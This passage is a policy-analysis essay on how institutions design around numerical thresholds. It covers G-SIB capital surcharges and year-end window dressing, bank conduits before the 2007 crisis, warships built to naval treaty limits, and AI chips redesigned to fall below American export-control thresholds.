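For the very largest banks, regulators had already adopted a broader measure after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where national authorities agree common standards, published a method in 2011 for identifying global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would endanger the financial system well beyond one country. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, describe the version in use through the 2010s. The Committee collected figures on 12 indicators from about 80 large banks, and worked out each bank's share of the total for each indicator. The score is the weighted average of those shares:

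score = 10,000 × sum over indicators of (weight × bank's figure ÷ total for all banks)

The factor of 10,000 converts the result to basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. The indicators fall into five equally weighted categories.

| Category | What it counts | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, including some commitments that are not on the balance sheet | Year-end |
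| Cross-border activity | Claims on, and debts to, parties in other countries | Year-end |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms; the bank's own securities | Year-end |
| Complexity | Face value of privately traded derivatives; assets that are hard to value; securities held for trading or sale | Year-end |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients; payments handled; securities underwritten | Year-end for custody, whole year for the others |

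A bank with 2% of the total on every indicator scores 200. If it halved its derivatives, it would lose about 7 points, because that indicator counts for a fifteenth of the score.

A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the G-SIB list, comes under closer supervision and must hold a capital surcharge, set as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets (its assets, each multiplied by a weight for how risky it is). The surcharge is 1% for scores from 130 to 229, the first of five "buckets". It rises by half a percentage point with each further 100 points, up to 2.5% in the fourth bucket, and is 3.5% in the fifth. Each boundary between buckets is what economists call a notch, because one extra point can raise the surcharge on all of a bank's risk-weighted assets by half a percentage point.

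American G-SIBs also calculate a second score, which replaces the substitutability category with a measure of short-term wholesale funding. This is money that a bank borrows for short periods from other financial firms and large investors, who can withdraw it quickly. Each score produces a surcharge, and the bank must hold the higher one. *How Do Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2021) reports that the second score has always produced the higher surcharge.

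No American bank has a score just below the G-SIB threshold of 130. In the data that Berry and colleagues used, the lowest score of any American G-SIB was 138, and the highest score of any other American bank was 62. American G-SIBs have more to gain at the boundaries between buckets.

### Banks that grew more slowly

The surcharge should make G-SIBs safer in two ways. The extra capital makes failure less likely, and the prospect of a lower surcharge gives banks a reason to become less systemically important. Violon, Durant and Toader (2020) looked for the second effect by comparing how G-SIBs changed after designation with how other large banks changed over the same years. Their data cover 97 large banks in 22 countries from 2005 to 2016, according to an earlier version of the study, *The impact of the identification of GSIBs on their business model*.

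Violon and colleagues found that banks designated as globally systemically important (G-SIBs) expanded their balance sheets more slowly than they otherwise would have, which also improved the ratio of their capital to their total assets. Their return on equity came under pressure, but their lending did not suffer. In a blog post for the Bank of France, Durant and Toader conclude that the G20 governments had achieved their aim of making these banks more resilient without reducing finance for the economy. That may be too favourable, because three other studies cited by Berry and colleagues looked specifically at corporate loans and found that G-SIBs lent less or charged more. The surcharges also left unchanged G-SIBs' ability to borrow more cheaply than other banks, which Violon and colleagues take to mean that investors still expected governments to rescue them.

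Goel, Lewrick and Mathur, in *Playing it safe* (2019), separate the chance that a bank gets into trouble from the damage it would then do. They estimated the chance with a statistical model fitted to data on about 500 large banks from 2005 to 2018. They counted a bank as distressed if its share price halved, or its credit rating fell below investment grade, within the following year. By this estimate, G-SIBs became much safer after the crisis, and safer than other large banks, mainly because they held more capital and relied on more stable funding. Weak profits limited the improvement. The model is fairly rough, as it classified banks correctly 71% of the time.

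Goel and colleagues used the G-SIB score to measure the damage a bank's failure would cause, and found that the average G-SIB's score had fallen relative to those of other banks. G-SIBs were already growing more slowly than their peers after the crisis, and the gap widened once the scoring method was in place. The G-SIBs also cut their derivatives and their holdings of securities.

Many rules changed in those years, and the crisis had given the largest banks their own reasons to retrench. To isolate the surcharge's effect, Goel and colleagues compared American and European G-SIBs, because short-term wholesale funding raises an American bank's surcharge but has no direct effect on a European one's. After 2012, American G-SIBs reduced their reliance on wholesale funding by about 7 percentage points more than European G-SIBs did, allowing for trends at other banks in each country. European G-SIBs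 reduced theirs by less than their peers did. Banks therefore seem to have responded to what the surcharge formula counted, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. In this case the response was useful, because dependence on wholesale funding had been a main source of distress in the crisis. It was also hard to fake, since American banks report this indicator as a daily average over the year.

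A fall in a G-SIB's score is weaker evidence of lower risk than a fall in its wholesale funding. Scores measure shares, so a bank's score can fall because other banks have grown. If a rival takes over the business that a G-SIB gives up, the system still holds as much of it as before. The shift can still be an improvement if the damage from a bank's failure grows faster than its size. For example, if damage is proportional to size to the power of 1.5, two banks of 50 units would together do about 30% less damage than one bank of 100. But this gain depends on the smaller banks not failing together, and Signature Bank and First Republic both failed within two months of Silicon Valley Bank.

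### Banks that shrank at year-end

Ten of the 12 indicators, carrying nearly 87% of the weight, measure the bank on the last day of its financial year. A bank can lower them for that day and raise them again in January, a practice known as window dressing. One low reading can reduce the capital requirement for a whole year. Under the American rule, a lower surcharge also takes effect a year sooner than a higher one would.

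Regulators publish the scores only once a year, so researchers have reconstructed them for the other quarters from data that banks file for other purposes. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2018), in *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?*, did this for 97 euro-area banks, eight of them G-SIBs, from late 2014 to the end of 2017. In the fourth quarter, scores fell by an average of 2.3 points at ordinary banks, by a further 3.2 points at banks that had to report their scores but were not G-SIBs, and by a further 11.6 points at G-SIBs. Among the reporting banks, the drop was larger for those whose score the year before had been within 20 or 30 points of a boundary between buckets. The G-SIBs' reconstructed scores also trended down across all quarters, which suggests that the long-term decline is not only an effect of the December readings.

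Garcia and colleagues had a larger sample of 166 banks in the European Union, with data up to early 2020, and could match all ten year-end indicators. They found that G-SIBs' scores fell by nearly 20 points on average at year-end, and by more than 70 at some banks. Without this drop, up to 13 banks would have faced heavier requirements in at least one year. Three would have joined the list, and ten would have been in a higher bucket. Together, these banks avoided holding more than €31 billion of capital a year. These estimates are probably too low, because banks also shrink somewhat at the end of other quarters, which makes the December drop look smaller than it is.

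Berry and colleagues compared the eight American G-SIBs with 19 other American banks up to mid-2020. The G-SIBs' second score, which sets their surcharge, fell by 4% to 5% in the fourth quarter relative to the other banks. Much of this came from one indicator, the face value of privately traded derivatives, which fell by 12%. If a bank scored between 530 and 554 in the first quarter, a fall of 4.4% by December would take it below 530 and lower its surcharge from 3% to 2.5%. The same percentage fall would leave the surcharge at 3% for a bank that scored between 555 and 629.

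Taxes, deposit insurance fees and customers' demand for cash at year-end can also lead banks to shrink in December, and Garcia and colleagues note that newspapers accused American banks of window dressing soon after the Civil War. But there is good evidence that the surcharge adds to the effect. G-SIBs with little capital to spare shrank more than the others. Those that already faced an equally high national surcharge, and so could gain nothing from a lower score, behaved much like other reporting banks. In the United States, indicators that banks report as averages did not fall in the fourth quarter. An earlier note, *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2020), used records of interest-rate derivatives going back to 1996. It found that after the surcharge began in 2016, G-SIBs' year-end holdings of the two largest types,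 swaps and forwards, fell by about 10% and 24% relative to other banks' holdings. The American results cover only eight G-SIBs, but they are consistent with the European ones.

### Compressed derivatives

American banks' preferred method, called compression, reduces the face value of their derivatives but not their exposure to the market. Suppose a bank has agreed to pay a fixed interest rate on $100 million in exchange for a variable rate, and has also agreed to receive the same fixed rate on $90 million. If rates move, the gains and losses on $90 million cancel out, so the bank and its partners can replace the two contracts with one on $10 million. The face value that counts towards the score falls from $190 million to $10 million, while the bank's exposure to interest rates does not change.

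Specialist firms run compression for many banks at once, using software that searches for contracts that offset each other. Banks can do it quickly and close to the end of the year. Standardized contracts such as interest-rate swaps are the easiest to compress, and they also showed the clearest fall in face value.

Compression probably has some benefit. A bank with fewer contracts has fewer to settle or dispute if it fails, and the complexity category exists partly because regulators worry about that. But compression doesn't change market risk, however long the lower figure lasts. Berry and colleagues estimate that the face value of derivatives at American G-SIBs fell by about a third relative to other banks once surcharges applied, in addition to the seasonal drop. They have little data from before the rule, so the size of that fall is uncertain. If compression accounts for most of it, face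 value has fallen permanently while much of the underlying risk is unchanged.

### The rest of the year

A bank that shrinks for the last two weeks of December is its usual size for the other fifty weeks, and it can fail in any of them. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors ran in March, and the run on conduits described below began in August. If a G-SIB that shrinks in December failed in either of those months, it would do the damage of a full-sized bank while holding the capital of a smaller one.

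Goel and colleagues' estimates allow a rough comparison of the damage avoided with the protection lost. In their main model, half a percentage point less capital raises the odds of distress by about 11%. If damage is proportional to the score, a bank whose surcharge falls by half a percentage point has to cut its score by about 10% to offset the higher odds. A bank that permanently lowered its score from 629 to 529, a 16% cut, would be less dangerous than before, even with the smaller surcharge. A bank that went from 554 to 529 would have cut its score by only 4.5%, and would have to reach 499 to offset the higher odds.

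Those figures assume that the cut is permanent. If the bank shrinks by 4.5% for only two weeks, its average reduction over the year is less than 0.2%, and it needs about 10%. The 10% is a rough guide because it comes from a correlation across banks and because many banks hold more capital than the rules require. But the two-week reduction would fall short even if the bank needed only 1%.

Window dressing by a few banks also raises the scores of the others, because most scores are shares of a total (Naylor, 2024). If a bank has 10 of the 100 units of some activity and its competitors cut theirs from 90 units to 80 at year-end, its share rises from 10% to 11.1%. It may then have to hold more capital, while the banks that shrank hold less. The second American score avoids this problem by multiplying each indicator by a fixed coefficient instead of dividing it by a world total.

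The December contraction can itself create risk. In Europe, much of it occurs in lending between financial firms, including repos. In a repo, one party sells a security and agrees to buy it back soon, often the next day, so the sale works as a secured loan. Banks use repos to borrow from firms with spare cash and lend to firms that need it. Ending repos can lower a bank's figures for size, interconnectedness and cross-border activity together. Behn and colleagues found that scores fell about 7 points more in the fourth quarter at banks that did a lot of repo business.

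When several of the largest banks withdraw on the same date, borrowers have to find other lenders and investors have to put their cash elsewhere. The market is thinner, so a shock it would absorb easily in October could do more harm in late December. Garcia and colleagues see a similar weakness developing in derivatives, where the year-end contraction has grown. They also studied the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares easily sold assets with the cash that might leave in a month-long crisis. G-SIBs raised theirs by about 15 percentage points at year-end, compared with about 30 for banks that did not have to report scores. A bank that shrinks to lower its score may therefore have less room to build up its liquid assets.

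The obvious remedy is to use averages, so that a bank would have to stay smaller all year to lower its score. Garcia and colleagues cite a study of American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, in which much of the window dressing of capital ratios disappeared after regulators made greater use of quarterly averages. Torstensson and Welz (2023), in *Policy options for addressing window dressing in the G-SIB framework*, warn that year-end reporting leads to misleading disclosures and mismeasured risk. The Basel Committee has consulted on changing its method to deal with the practice, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed revising the American surcharge. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026), writing for a lobby group of large banks in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, criticize the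 revision for only partly correcting fixed coefficients that have raised surcharges as the economy grew.

### Conduits: assets that left while the risk stayed

Averages would not have stopped the method that did the most damage in 2007, which was to hold assets in conduits. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) studies these companies, which banks set up to keep assets off their own balance sheets. A conduit bought loans, mortgages and other assets that typically ran for three to five years. It paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, a form of debt that usually fell due within 30 days, and repaid maturing paper by selling new paper. The buyers were mainly money market funds, which invest cash for savers and companies and may buy only very safe debt.

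Like a bank, a conduit borrowed for short periods and lent for long ones, but it had no insured deposits and almost no capital. By July 2007 conduits had $1.3 trillion of commercial paper outstanding, twice as much as at the start of 2004 and more than the total of outstanding US Treasury bills.

Money market funds trusted the paper because the sponsoring bank had promised to repay it. The wording of that promise determined how much capital the bank had to hold. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to pay off maturing paper whatever had happened to the conduit's assets, so regulators treated the bank as if it owned them. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to pay only if the assets were not in default. Regulators required much less capital for this guarantee because they reasoned that it left the risk of bad loans with the investors.

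In practice the liquidity guarantee covered nearly everything. Contracts defined default by things that change slowly, such as a credit rating falling below investment grade or the share of borrowers behind on their payments. But half of the paper had no more than 28 days to run, so investors who heard bad news could decline to buy new paper and collect their money when the old paper matured. The bank would then have to pay them in full, long before the assets met the definition of default.

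Moving loans to a conduit with a liquidity guarantee greatly reduced the capital a bank needed. A bank that held $100 of ordinary corporate loans on its balance sheet needed about $8 of capital, as did a bank that moved them to a conduit and gave a credit guarantee. If the bank gave a liquidity guarantee instead, American regulators required no capital until 2004 and a tenth of the normal amount, or 80 cents, after that. Most European regulators required none until their countries adopted the Basel II rules, which were coming into force in 2007 and required a fifth of the normal amount, or $1.60.

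American banks also had to meet a simpler test, which compared capital with total assets regardless of their risk. Most banks avoided this test for their conduits too. Accounting rules let a bank leave a conduit out of its total assets if it sold the conduit's "expected loss" to an outside investor. Conduit assets had rarely defaulted, so the expected loss was tiny, and by one estimate the notes sold for this purpose amounted to 0.1% of the assets. The bank kept the risk of a large, unexpected loss. Citibank restructured two conduits that had $93 billion of commercial paper between them, leaving less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

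Acharya and colleagues tested whether banks used conduits because of capital rules or for other reasons. They studied 126 American and European banks with more than $50 billion in assets from 2000 to 2006. Banks with less equity relative to total assets made more use of conduits with liquidity guarantees. An equity ratio one standard deviation higher went with about 40% less use than average. There was no such pattern for credit guarantees, which gave investors almost the same protection but saved the bank no capital. The timing of conduit growth also fits the capital explanation. Growth stopped in 2001, when the collapse of the energy company Enron led the authorities to reconsider such vehicles, and resumed in late 2004, after American regulators made the lower capital charge permanent.

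The official capital ratio, which uses risk-weighted assets, had almost no connection with banks' use of conduits. Acharya and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law. Banks short of capital had used conduits to keep that ratio steady, so by 2006 it was a poor guide to which banks were short of capital.

### Who bore the losses

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that had invested in American mortgages, because it could no longer value their assets. Within a day, the extra interest that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Many investors stopped buying the paper, and by December the amount outstanding had fallen from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion.

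Acharya and colleagues found no significant difference between conduits with liquidity guarantees and those with credit guarantees in how much commercial paper they could sell or what it cost them. If liquidity guarantees had left credit risk with investors, those investors should have pulled out faster than the ones with credit guarantees. Some conduits had weaker guarantees, which let the conduit delay repayment or covered only part of its debt. Their outstanding paper fell by about half relative to that of conduits with liquidity guarantees.

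The losses followed the same pattern. No conduit with a credit or liquidity guarantee had defaulted on its paper by the end of 2008. Among conduits with weaker guarantees, 7% of the paper defaulted where the conduit could delay repayment, and 17% where the guarantee was partial. Overall, investors got 97.5% of their money back on time. Nobody published the losses on the underlying assets, so Acharya and colleagues assumed a loss of 5% to 15%. On that assumption, sponsors would have lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, and outside investors less than $6 billion. These totals are only indicative, but sponsors bore more than 97% of the loss at either rate.

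Sachsen Landesbank, a German regional bank, had $1.3 billion of capital and sponsored conduits with $12.5 billion of commercial paper. A 15% loss on the conduits' assets would have been $1.9 billion, more than all of the bank's capital. The bank could not honour its guarantees, and on 17 August it became the first to need a rescue. Over the three days around 9 August, shares in a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than shares in a bank with no conduits. There was no such relationship in the first seven months of the year.

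Conduits are an extreme case of substitution. The rule counted assets on the balance sheet, so the bank replaced them with a promise to buy the same assets back at full price, which left all the risk with the bank. Because the bank shed no risk, the break-even inequality implies that any loss of capital made it more dangerous. The conduits also increased the risk of a run, because money market funds could leave within a month, while insured depositors have little reason to run. Selling the same assets without a guarantee would have reduced the banks' own risk, although the buyers would then have carried it.

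The main effect of a full capital charge would have been to make conduits unprofitable. Acharya and colleagues estimate that holding $8 of capital against $100 of assets cost a bank about 40 cents a year more than borrowing the same money. The few banks that disclosed their conduit income earned about 10 cents a year per $100 of assets, so a sponsor facing the full charge would have lost about 30 cents. Spain and Portugal required the full capital, and no Spanish or Portuguese bank sponsored a conduit. A full charge would not have covered every loss. Acharya and colleagues calculate that the 30 largest sponsors would have needed $69 billion more capital if their conduit assets had been on their balance sheets, which is about equal to the lowest estimate of total losses and a third of the highest.

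## Warships built to fit naval treaty limits

Governments have also set thresholds for one another. In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington to limit their navies. The official British text, His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), defines a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that exceeds 10,000 tons "standard displacement" or carries a gun with a bore of more than 8 inches. The treaty set national quotas for capital ships, which in practice meant battleships and battle cruisers, but let each country build as many cruisers below the threshold as it liked. Cruisers were fast, lightly armoured ships that scouted for the fleet and attacked or protected merchant shipping.

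Standard displacement is the weight of a ship ready for war, with crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) describes this definition as a compromise. An American ship had to carry enough fuel to cross the Pacific, so counting fuel would have left it with less weight for guns and armour than an Italian ship built for the Mediterranean.

### Why the treaty counted tons

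In a speech at the opening of the negotiations, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, told the delegates that capital-ship tonnage was a fair measure of the relative strength of navies (Harding and Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921). Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994) explains that tonnage was the simplest measure available, and that gun size, speed and armour usually increased with it. All three add weight, so the designer of a lighter ship had to sacrifice some gun size, speed or armour.

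Tonnage was a reasonable guide to fighting strength, but strength was a much less reliable guide to the underlying risk of war between the signatories. The governments also wanted to save money, and tonnage was a good measure for that purpose.

### The battleships that went

The reduction in capital ships was large. Salmond (1922), New Zealand's delegate, counted 30 American, 20 British and 18 Japanese ships to be scrapped or disarmed, 68 in all, in his report *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*. The five navies kept 70. Many of the 68 were old, but 13 of the American ships were still under construction. Apart from two ships allowed to Britain, the three largest navies could not start another capital ship until November 1931.

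A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended this pause to the end of 1936 and retired nine more capital ships (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced on the reference site NavWeaps). Each of the three navies could keep one of them for training if it removed some of the ship's guns and armour. Japan kept the Hiei on these terms and rebuilt it as a battleship after the treaties lapsed.

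Instead of scrapping all the unfinished ships, each country could turn two of them into aircraft carriers, which had a separate quota under the Washington treaty. The United States converted the battle cruisers Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan converted the Akagi and the Kaga. Both Japanese carriers took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Few people in 1922 expected carriers to replace battleships as the most important ships in a fleet.

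### Cruisers at the limit

The original American plan would have capped cruisers and destroyers too, at 450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan. These caps failed because France insisted on having 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the ships it would need to hunt them. Salmond reports the British argument that it had taken at least 3,000 vessels to counter German submarines during the war, though only nine or ten had operated near Britain's coasts at any one time.

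Before the treaty, a typical cruiser displaced 6,000 to 7,500 tons and carried 6-inch guns. By 1925, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, designers in all the leading navies were concentrating on the fastest and most powerful ships they could build within 10,000 tons. These ships, with 8-inch guns, became known as treaty cruisers. They are a clear case of bunching at a threshold, but many of them reached it because navies were building larger cruisers than before. A 7,000-ton cruiser was legal but would probably lose to a 10,000-ton one, so each navy built to the limit because it expected the others to. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) complained that navies wanted these ships "because they are the biggest and most powerful ships allowed in their class".

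The treaty was only one reason cruisers grew. Britain's Hawkins class, designed during the First World War, already displaced 9,750 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns, and in 1920 American planners had proposed ten cruisers of 10,000 tons. The treaty also limited the size of some ships. A 1927 article in Papers Past pointed out that navies had earlier built cruisers of 12,000 to 14,600 tons with 9.2-inch guns, which the treaty ruled out. Without the treaty, cruisers would probably have grown anyway, but they would have varied more in size and navies would have built fewer of them.

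France and Japan, which had smaller battleship quotas, made particular use of the freedom to build cruisers and submarines, according to Pen and Sword's *Warships After London*. They were substituting these ships for battleships, although a cruiser is a poor replacement for a battleship. According to the Naval Institute article, treaty cruisers could not survive contact with a line of battleships or last long against each other.

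Their bigger guns were also less of an advantage than they seemed. Fanning says an 8-inch shell weighed 250 pounds and a 6-inch shell 100 pounds. But the Naval Institute article put the 6-inch gun's rate of fire at two to three times that of the 8-inch gun, so the two fired about the same weight of shells per minute. The larger gun mainly added range and the ability to pierce armour.

### Geneva and London

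The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva from 20 June to 4 August 1927 to extend the limits to smaller ships. They failed because the Americans and the British needed different kinds of cruisers. The United States had few bases in the Pacific and wanted large, long-range ships with 8-inch guns. Britain had bases along the world's trade routes and wanted many smaller ships with 6-inch guns. According to Naval Gazing (2019), the American plan set a limit of around 250,000 tons, while Britain said it needed 70 cruisers. That tonnage would have allowed 25 ships of 10,000 tons or 38 of 6,500 tons.

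The failure made the competition worse for a time. Relations between the two countries reached their lowest point of the period, according to Hall (1982), and in 1929 Congress passed the largest naval construction bill in a decade. The London treaty then settled the matter by splitting cruisers into two classes and capping both.

| Limit for the end of 1936 | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
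|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 18 ships, 180,000 tons | 15 ships, 146,800 tons | 12 ships, 108,400 tons |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons |

The caps reduced some building plans. According to Papers Past's *Treaty Results*, the British navy minister said that Britain would drop three planned 8-inch cruisers and that the United States, which had planned 23, would complete no more than 15 before 1936. Britain also accepted a total of 50 cruisers instead of 70. France and Italy did not join this part of the treaty.

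Navies soon built ships with guns at or just below the new dividing line of 6.1 inches. The American Brooklyn class carried fifteen 6-inch guns on almost 10,000 tons, and Japan's Mogami class carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns. The Japanese designers had planned for a later change of turrets, and after the treaties ended, Japan replaced those guns with ten 8-inch ones, which were over the old limit.

### More fighting power from each ton

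A tonnage limit gives designers a reason to save weight, and some of their savings were real improvements. On the two battleships the treaty let it build, Britain put all the main guns forward of the bridge, which shortened the stretch of hull that needed the thickest armour. Japanese designers used armour plate as part of the hull's structure, which reduced the amount of ordinary steel they needed.

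Other weight savings left ships poorly protected. The first American treaty cruisers, the Pensacola class, had ten 8-inch guns and a speed of 32.5 knots, but their turret armour was at most 2.5 inches thick. The designers saved so much weight that the ships came out at 9,100 tons, 900 below the limit, and they could have used those 900 tons for protection. Fully loaded, with the fuel that the treaty did not count, each ship weighed about 11,500 tons.

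Germany's Deutschland class became the most famous example of a powerful warship with a small displacement. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited any new German battleship to 10,000 tons, enough for a slow coastal defense ship. But Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty, so that treaty's 8-inch gun limit did not apply to it. Between 1929 and 1936 it built three ships with six 11-inch guns each and a top speed of about 28 knots. They could outgun any treaty cruiser and outrun most battleships. Battle cruisers were the one type that was clearly both faster and stronger, and there were only seven in the world, according to the Naval Institute article.

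Welding and diesel engines helped to make this possible. Shipyards traditionally riveted overlapping steel plates. The German yards welded most of the hull instead, which needed less overlap and cut the hull's weight by about 15%. Diesel engines burned less fuel than steam turbines and gave the ships a range of roughly 10,000 nautical miles at 20 knots. This range suited them to raiding merchant shipping in distant oceans.

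Germany also understated the ships' displacement. It reported 10,000 tons, but naval reference books put the first ship at between about 10,600 and 11,700 tons, and the last at about 12,000. The first ship therefore exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by about 600 to 1,700 tons. If a riveted hull would have weighed 4,000 tons, welding saved 600, so breaking the limit gave the designers at least as much extra weight to use as welding did.

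A warship can be stronger than its declared tonnage suggests because its design is efficient or because the declaration is false. The effect on an enemy is the same, but the two cases call for different remedies, because inspectors with access to the shipyards could have caught only the false declaration. The Washington and London treaties did not provide for inspectors and relied on each government to report its own ships' measurements. Japan declared the Mogami class at 8,500 tons when the real figure was more than 11,000, and Naval Gazing considers these ships probably the worst breach of the tonnage limit.

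France responded to the Deutschland by starting the 26,500-ton battleship Dunkerque in 1932, and Italy answered the French with ships of at least 35,000 tons. The Washington quotas allowed both countries to build these ships, but a German design meant to fit a 10,000-ton limit had helped restart battleship building in Europe.

### The Tomozuru

The London treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, presumably because such small vessels could do little harm. Japan's navy, short of destroyers under its new quota, planned 20 Chidori-class torpedo boats of 535 tons each. Together they would have totaled 10,700 tons, about a tenth of Japan's destroyer allowance. Each was to carry four torpedo tubes and three 5-inch guns. That was half as many guns as Japan's largest destroyers carried, on less than a third of the displacement.

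Guns and torpedo tubes sit on deck, where their weight makes a ship easier to capsize. A ship rights itself after a roll only if its centre of gravity is low enough, and in a small warship the margin may be just two or three feet. If builders add a weight w at a height h above the centre of gravity of a ship weighing W, the centre of gravity rises by

w × h ÷ (W + w)

Putting 30 tons of weapons 15 feet above a 535-ton boat's centre of gravity would raise that centre of gravity by about 0.8 feet. On a 1,700-ton destroyer, the same weapons would raise it by less than 0.3 feet. The Chidori's designers could add little ballast to compensate, because it would have used up the tonnage they were trying to save.

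The Tomozuru, one of the first boats of the Chidori class, entered service on 24 February 1934. On 12 March it capsized in a storm, and about 100 of its 113 crew died. The navy had to check the stability of its other recent ships and rebuild some of them. It gave the surviving Chidori boats smaller guns and half as many torpedo tubes, and their displacement rose to 600 tons. It also cancelled the 16 boats it had not yet built. Their replacements, the Ōtori class, displaced 840 tons, which suggests how large a boat with such weapons needed to be.

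The treaty's negotiators wanted to reduce the risk of war between navies, but the exemption gave Japan a reason to put heavy weapons on a hull too small to carry them. Avoiding the limit therefore endangered the boat's crew, a risk the negotiators had not been thinking about. The overloaded boats also added little to Japan's strength, since the navy had to remove many of the weapons that had made them worth building.

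### Did the treaties lower the risk of war?

Tonnage figures give a rough idea of how much of the battleship competition moved into cruisers. The American plan of 1921 would have cancelled about 1.08 million tons of new capital ships, but the final treaty restored about 170,000 tons, leaving a cut of about 910,000. The London limits on 8-inch cruisers add up to 435,200 tons for the three navies, a little under half of the cut. This is a high estimate of the substitution by 8-inch cruisers, because navies would have built some of them anyway and none could do a battleship's work. Including submarines would increase the total substitution.

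Historians disagree about how much of the cut was due to the treaty. Gamble (1993), in *Decline of the Dreadnought*, notes that scholars have emphasized economic weakness as Britain's reason for accepting limits. Fanning thinks neither Britain nor Japan could afford a naval race, and that Hughes knew the American public would not pay for one. If so, all three countries might have cancelled ships without a treaty. But none wanted to stop alone, and a formal agreement made stopping safer for each of them.

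The Naval Institute article was more critical, arguing that the new cruisers would raise naval spending "all along the line" as other types of ship changed to cope with them. It conceded that treaty cruisers were essentially defensive, because they used up tonnage that could have gone into ships better suited to attacking trade. Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy* credits the Washington conference with a new basis for diplomacy to replace the one the First World War had destroyed. Fanning also admires the 1922 settlement, which combined limits on ships with political agreements about China and the Pacific. But he argues that by the later 1930s tight budgets and public support for disarmament had kept Britain and the United States from outbuilding Japan while they still could.

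The treaties probably did reduce the danger of a serious Anglo-American quarrel, despite the setback at Geneva. Their effect on the risk of war with Japan is much less clear. The Washington treaty froze fortifications on many Pacific islands, which reassured Japan but, in Fanning's view, made it nearly impossible for the United States to defend the Philippines. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's chief delegate saw an advantage in limits that would also shrink the American fleet. Many Japanese officers saw only an inferior quota. The London treaty set off a political crisis in Japan, during which a gunman fatally wounded the prime minister who had accepted it. In 1931 Japan's army began its conquest of Manchuria, a land campaign that limits on warships could not prevent. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington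 treaty, and the limits on its fleet ended in December 1936, five years before Pearl Harbor.

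## AI chips redesigned to fall below export-control limits

Like the naval treaties, American export controls on AI chips set numerical limits, and designers then built products to fit them. The controls began in October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said they were meant to limit China's ability to develop AI and supercomputers for military use and surveillance. The Bureau's examples included faster military decisions, autonomous weapons, and the design of nuclear weapons and missiles. For some of these purposes, China would need to train AI models and then run them.

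A company needs a licence to send a chip above the limits to China, and in 2022 the Bureau adopted a presumption that it would deny most applications. A chemical site above its threshold can keep its stock if it adds safeguards, but the Bureau usually refuses the chip sale, which removes nearly all the risk from that sale. This puts e close to 1 in the break-even condition, so a redesigned chip that reaches China almost always carries more risk than an original kept out of China. The redesigned chip may still carry much less risk than free sale of the original would, depending on how useful it still is for AI.

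### The 2022 test and the chips that passed it

Developers train large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Most of the leading GPUs come from the American company Nvidia. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results, so the 2022 export-control test measured how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

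The first measure, processing performance, is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip reaches by doing 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16) or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8). The second measure, the transfer rate, is the amount of data a chip can exchange with other chips per second, in both directions combined. Its threshold was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

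A chip needed a licence only if it reached both the processing threshold and the data-transfer threshold, so a chip with slower links was exempt however fast it calculated. Nvidia's A100 was just over the first threshold and exactly at the second, which suggests that officials set the limits with that chip in mind. Within weeks, Nvidia was selling a version for China called the A800. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reported that its transfer rate was 400 GB/s, below the threshold. In 2023 Nvidia did the same with the newer H100, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used the modified chip, the H800, according to Data Center Dynamics.

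| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Processing performance | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Above both 2022 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

The rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s, and Nvidia told Reuters that nobody could do this with the A800. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* noted reports that the A800's other main specifications matched or nearly matched the A100's.

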